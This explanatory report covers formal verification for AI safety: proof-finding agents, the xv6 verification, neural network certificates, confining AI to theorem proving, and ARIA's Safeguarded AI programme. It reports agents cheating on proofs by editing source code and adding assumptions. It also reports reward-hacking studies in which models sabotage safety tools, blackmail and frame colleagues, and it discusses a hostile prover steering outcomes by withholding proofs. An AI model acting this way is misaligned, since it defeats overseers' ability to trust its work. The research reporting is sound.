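A claim can be checked quickly only if it has a reasonably short proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a puzzle about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824, which a computer can check almost instantly. They also proved that no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825, but their proof filled 200 terabytes. A safety proof resembles the second result because it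 has to show that no harmful case exists.

Checking can also be slow in large projects. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in one part of seL4's proofs takes more than a minute to process because of complex dependencies between files.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His result implies that no program can correctly decide, for every controller, whether it is safe. Given any program X, one can build a controller that runs X and then, if X stops, drives a robot arm into a forbidden zone. This controller is safe exactly when X never stops, so a perfect safety checker could solve Turing's problem.

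This rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that sometimes fails to find a proof and blocks a safe program, as a gatekeeper does. Engineers can also still choose systems that are easy to verify. If they put the arm's usual check between this controller and the motor, they can prove that the arm is safe without knowing anything about X.

Turing's result applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A verifier could in principle examine every state of a real computer, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

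Many verification problems are NP-hard, so every known method takes an impractically long time on some cases. But the systems engineers build are often much easier to verify than these hardest cases. Programs called SAT solvers can fail on contrived puzzles with a few hundred variables, yet they routinely handle chip-design problems with a million.

If a hostile AI deliberately proposed plans that are hard to verify, the gatekeeper would block them. It would be a bigger problem if most of the *useful* plans for some task were hard to verify. Theory does not settle whether they are, so the best evidence is what people and AI systems have proved so far.

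### The record before AI

For decades, the record on verification effort was discouraging. The best-known example is the operating-system kernel seL4. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code when its developers first verified it in 2009, and that the whole proof development came to about 200,000 lines. The developers put the total proof effort at about 20 person-years, including 9 on general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken them about 2 person-years.

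Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added one feature, a new way for programs to reply to messages, updating the proofs took about a person-year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* adds that people working on such a proof never know how close they are to finishing.

The effort needed for verification also rises steeply with size. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied the seL4 proofs and other large verification projects, and found that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. An earlier study had found that effort is roughly proportional to proof length. If both patterns held for much larger systems, a statement ten times as large would take a hundred times as much work. The seL4-specific proofs took about 11 person-years, so a hundred times as much work would be about 1,100 person-years.

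Quadratic growth is far slower than the exponential growth that complexity theorists warn about. Engineers can also reduce the amount of proof needed by dividing a system into parts and verifying each one separately. If the parts hardly depended on each other, ten statements of size 1 would need a tenth as much proof as one statement of size 10.

Verification improved security where people had the resources to do it. The US military's HACMS programme tested its work with red teams, groups of experts hired to attack a system. At the start, they could easily take over the programme's aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt critical software and put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In 2015 a red team that controlled one part of the helicopter's computer had six weeks to break out of that part or disrupt the flight, and could do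 neither.

The engineers verified only a small core of the helicopter's software and relied on it to contain the rest, much as a gatekeeper contains an AI. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS as evidence that verification can withstand attack "on real systems", but notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size.

### AI as a proof finder

AI has quickly become better at writing programs with proofs that they meet their specifications. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested language models on 10,868 formal specifications, asking for a program and a proof for each. In Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 82 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one model. In Lean, where the models had to write out more of the proof, the figure was 27 percent. Models failed more often on longer programs, but specification length was a poor guide to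 difficulty.

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, returned to 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 percent of them in 2025, and under similar conditions the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6 percent. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of theorems. With these changes, it solved 60.3 percent within ten model calls, at about 26 cents per solved task, and 95.0 percent within 50 calls.

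Results with the better set-up also depended on the model. With the same tools and 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0 percent of tasks while generating and reading twice as much text per task, and the even smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 24.6 percent. Progress was sometimes sudden. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 after 20 calls and 42 after 30.

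By October 2026, EasyProver, the system described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), had solved nearly all the problems in the standard tests. It uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training. One agent works on a proof and can start others to try different strategies or prove intermediate results. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. A separate program confirms that the final proof is complete and that the agents have not altered the statement being proved.

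| Test in Lean or a similar language | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 423 tasks | 22.5% (2025) | 95.0% (May 2026) |
| VERINA, 189 tasks | 4.9% (2025) | 100% (October 2026) |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 7.8% (early 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |
| NTP4VC, 600 statements about real software | 3.0% (early 2026) | 99.5% (October 2026) |

The October figures count a task as solved if the system either proved or disproved the statement. For NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 statements and disproved 9. In the test behind the earlier *AlgoVeri* figure, the models did much better in Dafny, reaching 40.3 percent. Faulty tasks had also made AI look worse than it was. When Sosso and colleagues considered only tasks with correct specifications, one agent proved all 32 from CLEVER and 159 of 183 from VERINA.

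These tests mostly involve short programs written for verification. Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test by having AI write solutions to programming puzzles in ordinary Rust, then translating them into Lean automatically. The proofs must handle details that mathematicians can usually ignore, such as loops, changes to memory, and numbers too large for the computer to store. EasyProver, given half an hour per statement, proved 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements about these programs. It proved 84.1 percent of the statements about unusual inputs but only 31.0 percent of those setting out a program's full requirements. An AI wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false, but many are probably true and hard to prove.

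AI has improved just as fast at formal mathematics. In August 2025, Seed-Prover, a leading system, had solved just over half of a large set of problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students. EasyProver solved 669 of 672, as well as all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Ganguly and colleagues note that the model's training data may have included informal solutions to some of these problems, but the formal proofs are valid either way.

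### An operating system in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6. MIT uses xv6, a small operating system, for teaching, and it was not designed with verification in mind.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
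| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |

Even if both researchers worked full time, 102 days amounts to less than seven months of one person's time. The comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 team had to invent methods that later researchers could build on. But the xv6 proof covers more in some respects. It applies to the exact machine instructions that the processor runs, with eight cores running at once, and it allows for a power failure at any moment.

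By one of the theorems, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The proofs do not show that one program cannot leak data to another.

The search for proofs exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one case, the agents could not prove that a function would always return the right file, because the kernel never checked whether someone had deleted the folder containing it. The missing check could crash the whole system.

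The agents also tried to cheat. While stuck on another proof, one of them changed the xv6 source code to make the theorem easier, and on a later attempt an agent added the missing fact as an assumption. The theorem turned out to be unprovable because of a real bug. The researchers caught the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official code, and they caught the added assumption because an automatic report listed every assumption behind the final theorem. This is good evidence that people can use an untrusted AI to find proofs, as long as they control the statement and the assumptions.

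The researchers still planned the overall approach and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not read the proofs, which a checker confirmed. Finding the proof had taken the most effort for seL4, but the xv6 work was limited by the human judgement available for deciding what to prove.

### Proofs about neural networks

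Checking each action may be too slow, or harm may come from a long series of actions, so Dalrymple's design also allows developers to verify a neural controller before deployment. They then have to prove a property of the network itself.

The property that researchers have proved most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Let *x* be a photograph, *c* its correct label and *f*ₖ(*x*) the network's score for label *k*. The claim is

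*f*꜀(*x′*) > *f*ₖ(*x′*) for every other label *k*,

for every image *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount *ε*. This covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical to *x*. The proof provides no information about a different photograph of the same object.

A tiny network shows why proving even a simple limit on a network's output can be difficult. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the network adds the results. Each neuron's output is at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. A verifier can prove this by considering *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 separately. If 30 neurons each need such a split, there could be more than a billion combinations.

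Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by splitting only where the quick limit is too loose. The largest networks they could handle grew from a few hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million by 2022. The program α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Dalrymple cites, every year from 2021 to 2024. Recent contests have included small transformers (the type of network behind language models) and neural controllers for simple physical systems.

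The number of neurons in a verified network is a misleading measure of progress, because a verifier might prove local robustness for a large network but fail to prove a more general property of a much smaller one. Safety usually requires the general property, such as a guarantee that a controller will not crash from any permitted starting position.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also argues that proofs are irrelevant to the real model if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

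Rounding can matter. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors to find images that fooled a network even though a verifier had declared it robust for them. However, verifiers can calculate the largest possible rounding error and allow for it, just as the arm's verifier allows for overshoot. The limits become looser, but the proof still applies.

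Hatfield-Dodds's point about size is much stronger, at least for general-purpose language models. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of only ten items, and changing one item can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for the properties people care about most, such as never trying to deceive a user. Verifying the weights would therefore require a specification even harder to write than one for the model's effects on the world.

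### Understanding as a shortcut

Understanding how a network works might make proofs about it much shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea, which they call "compact proofs", on 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. If each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a network on every list proves how often it is right, but this quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

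Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the networks choose a number. Roughly, each network pays most attention to the largest number in the list and copies it to the output. A proof can calculate how strongly the network favours larger numbers and how reliably it copies them, without running every list. They compared 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network achieved. A more faithful account of how the network works led to a better guarantee.

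The main obstacle was "structureless" error. Real networks only approximate a neat algorithm, and the remaining errors have no pattern that a short proof can use. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error between −0.01 and 0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total will rarely be much more than 0.1. But a proof that can't use any pattern in the errors has to allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up until the guarantee is worthless.

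The experiment gives some hope that AI could help verify networks, since a capable AI might find structure that people miss. But picking the largest of a few numbers is a very simple task, and large language models probably contain a lot of structureless error.

### Learned certificates

Another approach is to prove that a network's behaviour is safe without explaining how the network works. The proof can use a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence guarantees that the behaviour is safe. Ammann's thesis describes neural network certificates as promising for systems such as power grids, where writing out a proof as a formula may be infeasible.

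Suppose the robot arm is heavy and cannot stop instantly. Its brakes reduce its speed by 50 centimetres per second every second, so at position *p* and speed *v* it needs *v*²/100 centimetres to stop. Define

*B*(*p*, *v*) = *p* + *v*²/100 − 100.

*B* is negative whenever the arm can still stop before the forbidden zone. At position 90 and a speed of 30, for example, *B* is −1, but at a speed of 35 it is 2.25. To prove that a controller is safe, a verifier needs to confirm three things about forward movement:

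- *B* is negative at every permitted starting point.
- *B* is zero or more everywhere in the forbidden zone.
- If *B* is negative, it is still negative after the controller's next action.

The arm then never enters the zone, however long it runs. The verifier checks only single steps, so it does not have to simulate long series of moves.

Engineers can work out this *B* from basic physics. For a more complicated system, a training program can produce a neural network to serve as *B*. A verifier searches for states that break one of the conditions and rejects the network as a certificate if it finds any. The training program then uses those states to improve the network, and the process repeats until the verifier proves that none remain.

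Certificates also exist for systems that involve chance. Suppose a function *V* is never negative, starts at 1, is at least 1,000 in every dangerous state, and on average never increases from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the probability were higher, the average value of *V* would have to rise above 1.

In 2024 Mirco Giacobbe and colleagues used learned certificates to verify standard hardware designs, and outperformed leading academic and commercial tools. Physical systems with neural controllers are harder to verify, because the verifier must check the controller and the certificate together across every relevant state. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cases for an arm with a position and a speed, but 10²⁰ for a system with ten variables. Good verifiers do not need to check every case separately,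 but this growth in the number of cases explains why most successes so far involve systems with few variables.

Certificates therefore help most with specialised controllers, which is how Dalrymple plans to use them. They don't offer a way to verify a general-purpose language model, because no agreed list of variables describes every situation it might face, and there is no function *B* for "harmless".

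### Verifying outputs and verifying minds

The effort of finding proofs has fallen more than that of any other part of verification, and there is no sign that it has stopped falling. A more capable AI produces more complicated outputs, but it is also better at proving things about them, and it can choose a design partly because the design is easy to prove safe. In software verification, AI has so far improved faster than the tasks have become harder.

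Checking AI proofs takes more work in total because they are much longer than human proofs. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. But the extra work is mostly computation, which engineers can spread across many machines. Ammann's thesis includes plans for proof checkers that run in parallel and do not repeat old checks when someone adds a new fact.

AI also speeds up writing specifications and world models, but people still have to decide whether they are right, as the errors in CLEVER showed. This requires more human attention when a capable AI takes on tasks that people understand less well, and that attention may become the main limit on how much anyone can verify.

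Of the work involved in verification, proving things about a network's weights is the most likely to grow faster than capability. Better tools make any given network easier to verify, so a controller that is too large to verify today may be manageable in a few years. But the most capable AI systems tend to be very large networks with a very wide range of behaviour, and they keep changing. By the time researchers could verify one of today's leading models, developers would probably be using one that is much harder to verify.

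Designs that verify an AI's outputs and leave its weights unverified have an advantage as capabilities grow, because checking an answer need not get harder. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks to give a proof with each answer. In one task, the network must find the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 212 and 159, it might answer 53 and give 212 − 159 = 53 as the proof. Anyone can confirm that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no number larger than 53 can divide both. This check is equally easy whether the answer came from a small network or a superintelligence.

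The distinction between verifying an AI and verifying its output no longer holds when the output is another AI. If an AI designs a neural network to run a factory, approving the network once and then letting it run freely would require proving something about its weights. The alternative is to put a gatekeeper around the new network too and check each of its actions. That keeps the proofs manageable, but only for actions whose effects someone can model.

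## Could capable AI be confined to code, mathematics and hardware?

Developers could stay within what people can model by giving the most powerful AI only jobs with an exact specification and a small world model, such as writing sorting programs, proving theorems and designing computer chips. The specification for a circuit that adds numbers is a line of arithmetic, and the world model has to describe a piece of silicon but no people, cells or markets. Supporters hope an AI confined to such work would have little chance to do harm, and that its products would help protect people from less careful developers' AI.

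### An AI that sees only a theorem prover

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a strict version of this idea as an easy way to supply the verifier with proofs. The AI interacts only with a formal theorem prover, software for building and checking proofs, and may only add proved facts to a library. It is trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it learns little about the outside world and never learns to discuss other subjects with people. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this would limit its potential to seek power.

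The design limits both what the AI learns and what its output can do. Developers could apply either limit alone. They could train a model on all subjects but accept only proofs as output, or train a model only on mathematics but connect it to a robot.

An AI confined to code, mathematics and hardware could still learn what it would need to attack the machine it runs on, because computer science includes computer security and the methods for training AI. More general AI systems would also have to prepare its training material, by indexing the literature and translating it into formal statements.

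Christian Szegedy, a co-author of the 2024 paper, originally proposed the training method for a much more ambitious purpose. His *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that building a superhuman mathematician was the best route to machines that surpass people at reasoning in general. Because mathematical reasoning applies to anything people can describe precisely, he expected a system that could learn any area of mathematics to cope with any science once someone had formalized it. If he is right, the theorem-proving AI could work on other subjects as soon as someone gave it formal descriptions of them.

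### Today's proof-finding systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes fairly close to the confined design. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion weights that was trained first on about 300 billion words and word fragments of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs. In the main stage of training, it tried to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean and lost a point for every step, so shorter proofs scored higher. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after days of computation.

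A general-purpose model based on Google's Gemini wrote the practice problems by turning about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. This is a fairly safe way to use such a model, because even a mistranslated problem is a valid exercise. A hostile model could influence what the network practised, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false proof.

Other developers have since abandoned the limit on learning. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) connected Lean to the general-purpose agent Claude Code without special training. The agent could also query other companies' models for ideas. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest, mostly on a budget of about $50 each, though the hardest took about $1,000. EasyProver, which had near-perfect scores by October 2026, also runs on a general model. Provers built this way improve whenever a better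 general model comes out, so developers have little reason to train a narrow model from scratch.

Liu and colleagues report another advantage over older provers. While helping to formalize a research paper, the agent found and corrected some incorrect formal statements. Mathematicians will often want this, but it could be dangerous in safety work, because a proof is useful only if people control what it proves.

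### Which theorem would help?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, has said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, building an AI to find it "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He thinks such an AI might be much easier to build safely than one that acts in the world, but he doesn't know of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

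Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, explains the difficulty through an imaginary conversation in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI until Bob agrees that it might be safe. In the final version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI submits a proof of it from the standard axioms of mathematics. A checker outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob says the system might work but is "now useless". When Alice suggests using it on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, Bob asks how that would save the world.

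Bob complains that AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want. Most of their work is "in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Alice's machine would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but Bob's own field only perhaps a month ahead. An AI that could also propose theorems, such as one about a new design for a safe AI, would be much more useful, but it could hide a flaw in the design. The most obvious theorem to ask for is that some AI is safe, and nobody can yet state that formally.

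Attempts to answer Yudkowsky have been weak. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers 20 ideas, from unbreakable encryption to a provably harmless chatbot. Commenters objected that many of them cannot be stated formally, and the person who wrote the list thought only two or three were practical. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using the AI to earn more than $100 billion and spending it on an international organisation to find and stop dangerous AI research. That plan depends on money and diplomacy, so a fortune from any other source would work as well. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* rates finding proofs and designing software or hardware to a specification as "Pretty clearly possible, but probably not pivotal", where a pivotal act is one that would decisively reduce the danger from other AI.

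### Verified software and hardware as a defence

A proof can be worth having even if it doesn't remove the danger by itself. Bob's complaint is also weaker in security engineering, where people often know what they want to prove.

One example is a firewall, which controls the messages that pass between a computer and a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, and AI is letting more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the UK agency that funds his programme. The specification might say that only messages signed by the station at the other end may pass. If the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the secret keys hold, even a superintelligence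 could not get an unsigned message through.

AI could also translate old programs from C, a language prone to memory errors, into Rust. Unusually, the old program can serve as most of the specification, so nobody has to describe what the program is for. The world model covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues say that researchers have solved some simple cases, but "the same behaviour" becomes harder to define when the two programs have very different structures. The specification must also exclude the old program's security flaws, or a faithful translation would preserve them.

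Special chips could do more to reduce the danger from other AI, because even a reckless developer needs hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in a certain region, stop after a set time, or have a remote off switch. Suppose a chip computes only while it holds a permit that a regulator signs every 30 days. The rule is short, but the world model must include the chip's clock and every way of tampering with it. An AI could design the chip and prove that it works, but governments would have to require such chips, and developers could keep using old ones until they wore out.

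These measures protect against attacks through software and against unlicensed computing. They would not stop an AI from manipulating people or designing a pathogen. A powerful prover would also help attackers, since the skills used to secure software can also be used to find flaws in insecure software. Attackers have the advantage in the short term because most existing software has not been proved secure, but defenders have it in the long term because one proof can rule out a whole class of attacks.

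### From tool to agent

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can't replace work on making general AI safe. He thinks "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves the acting to people, is unstable. Once a developer releases such a tool, someone will ask it for the best action and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A few lines of code that repeat the question and carry out each answer, which he calls "a trivial for-loop", turn the tool into an agent.

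People can often rewrite a question about the best action as a mathematical problem for a theorem prover. Suppose the robot arm's gripper is at 60 centimetres and its owner wants it near 90. The owner asks the prover for a number *d* such that, in the world model, a move of *d* is certain to end between 85 and 95. The prover returns 30, with a proof that the gripper will stop between 87 and 93. A short program sends the 30 to the motor, reads the new position and writes the next problem. The whole system now pursues a goal in the physical world, although the prover still does only mathematics.

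The formal model people supply determines what such a loop can achieve. Someone with an accurate model of a company's computer network could ask for a series of messages that ends with a stolen database. Nobody has a formal model of how to win an election, so for now a pure theorem prover would be little use for winning one. A prover built on a general-purpose AI gives less protection, because the same AI could help write the missing formal model.

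Developers could avoid much of this problem by keeping the prover private and releasing only the programs it verifies. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool then extracted the network's method as ordinary Python code. They translated the method into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The resulting program can only add numbers, even if someone calls it in a loop.

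Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to developers who don't confine their AI. A careful developer can confine a prover, but proofs about that prover don't stop a rival from selling an agent. Tegmark would address this with a law banning AI with general human-level abilities unless its developers can give quantitative safety bounds, much as governments ban medicines whose makers cannot say how often side effects occur.

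### Do skills stay in one subject?

If mathematical training also improved an AI's other abilities, a prover could become more dangerous than its job requires. Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of a general language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025). One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, trying the problems itself and earning a reward for right answers. The table gives their percentage scores in other subjects.

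| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation damaged some abilities. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models. The difference matters for confinement because AlphaProof learned mostly by reinforcement.

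The Qwen model had already been trained on text about medicine and programming, however, so the experiment shows that mathematical practice can strengthen abilities a general model already has, not that a network trained only on mathematics would learn to plan a journey or treat a patient. Theorems contain no facts about diseases, but skill at pursuing goals might carry over to other work, since mathematicians constantly set themselves smaller results to prove on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky thinks that learning to prove theorems may involve much of the same thinking as manipulating people, though he does not rule out a superhuman prover that lacks goals of its own.

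Training a general model on formal proof may increase the capabilities that safety researchers worry about. ARIA plans to open-source its verification tools, partly so that leading AI companies can use them to train better models. This should lead to more verified software, but it will not keep AI narrow.

### Do values stay in one subject?

Bad behavior learned in coding can spread too. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, while training on coding tasks. It then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

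Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as having the program quit before the tests ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. After 24 training steps, the models that had discovered cheating did it almost every time.

The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Among models that had learned to cheat, the average score across ten measures of misconduct rose clearly during training, to between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

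The remedy that worked was to permit cheating during training, a method called inoculation prompting. One version of the instructions included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat, probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate its behaviour with breaking rules. Anthropic also found this the most reliable of the remedies it tried. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's ordinary safety training had only partly worked, because the model behaved well in conversation but not in programming.

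Giving models permission to cheat in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults. The models then spoke well of it, even under hostile questioning. But once they learned to cheat, their misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. What a model said about cheating therefore poorly predicted how cheating would affect it. Jose and Stastny also report that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

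Inoculation can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way behaved well in standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. After additional training on examples that were 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. These experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the effect was generally weaker when models learned from their own outputs. Still, an AI confined to programming would work in the setting where such misbehaviour tends to appear, so good behaviour in conversation would be weak evidence that it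 was safe.

The models in these reward-hacking experiments became more misaligned because they learned to cheat, though, not because they were trained on code. Models trained on a version of the problems that blocked the cheats did not become more misaligned. This favours formal proof as a training task, because a program can pass a test by detecting it, but a proof has to cover every input. Dalrymple makes the same point in ARIA's interview. A model that only proves given statements has especially little room to cheat. A model that writes programs has more, and one satisfied a faulty sorting specification with a program that returned an empty list. None of these experiments rewarded models for formal proofs, so they don't show whether the values of a model trained that way would stay harmless.

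The limit on output protects people even if those values go wrong. If nothing leaves the machine except proofs of statements that people chose, a hostile prover cannot argue with anyone or pass off a false theorem, but it can still withhold proofs. Suppose engineers submit ten firewall designs and build the first one that the AI proves secure. By withholding proofs for the other nine, the AI chooses which design gets built, and it could pick one with a weakness that the specification does not cover.

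## What happened when a government funded the idea?

In 2024 the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research that is unlikely to happen without its help, backed the gatekeeper design with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA made Dalrymple the programme's director. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

Under the programme's plan, teams would first show that powerful AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under a mathematical safety guarantee. A successful demonstration would then help build political agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA (2025) told applicants that a proof of concept would establish an alternative route to "safe and transformative AI". The programme could not put a gatekeeper around every dangerous AI, so most of the safety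 benefit depended on others copying the demonstration.

### The original plan

ARIA divided the work into three strands: scaffolding, machine learning and applications. The scaffolding strand would produce a language for writing world models and specifications, and software to store them and check proofs. The machine-learning teams would adapt leading AI models to help experts describe complicated systems and to train controllers that a verifier could check. The application teams would try out the results in industry.

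ARIA funded 22 projects on the mathematics behind the language and asked them to jointly produce one definition, as long as a dissertation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed and Mirco Giacobbe's project on certificates for systems that involve chance as active. ARIA also sought economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how the public could have a say in the limits on risk.

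The call for applications suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It said the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

Published results from the application projects are modest. In SAILS, a project that ARIA features, the start-up HASH studied the supply chains that deliver medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation, but it does not include a gatekeeper controlling a real supply chain.

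The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes another project, on AI that manages business processes. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to model such processes with probabilities and analyse them with PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. They would then compare automated systems with safety benchmarks. Ammann's May 2026 thesis still describes safe AI control of energy grids and clinical trials as something that would follow if the programme succeeded.

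### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would have to meet strict standards of governance and security. In the first phase, ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview with ARIA. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had found the same in its tests. He now expected general models to gain many of the abilities the programme needed without special effort, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What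 if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The forecast has held up well for finding proofs, where EasyProver succeeded with a general model. Outside games, there is less evidence that general models can help experts model complicated systems, which is the strand's other main task.

The cancellation also had a drawback that better general models do not remove. The non-profit's job was to develop the complete gatekeeper workflow, which might fail even if each step works separately. For example, a model detailed enough to be accurate might be too complicated to verify. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that other people could later use to build such a workflow.

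In the first half of 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, though the existing projects could finish. Its reason had more to do with the spread of AI than with the projects. The programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way for developers to offer access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.)

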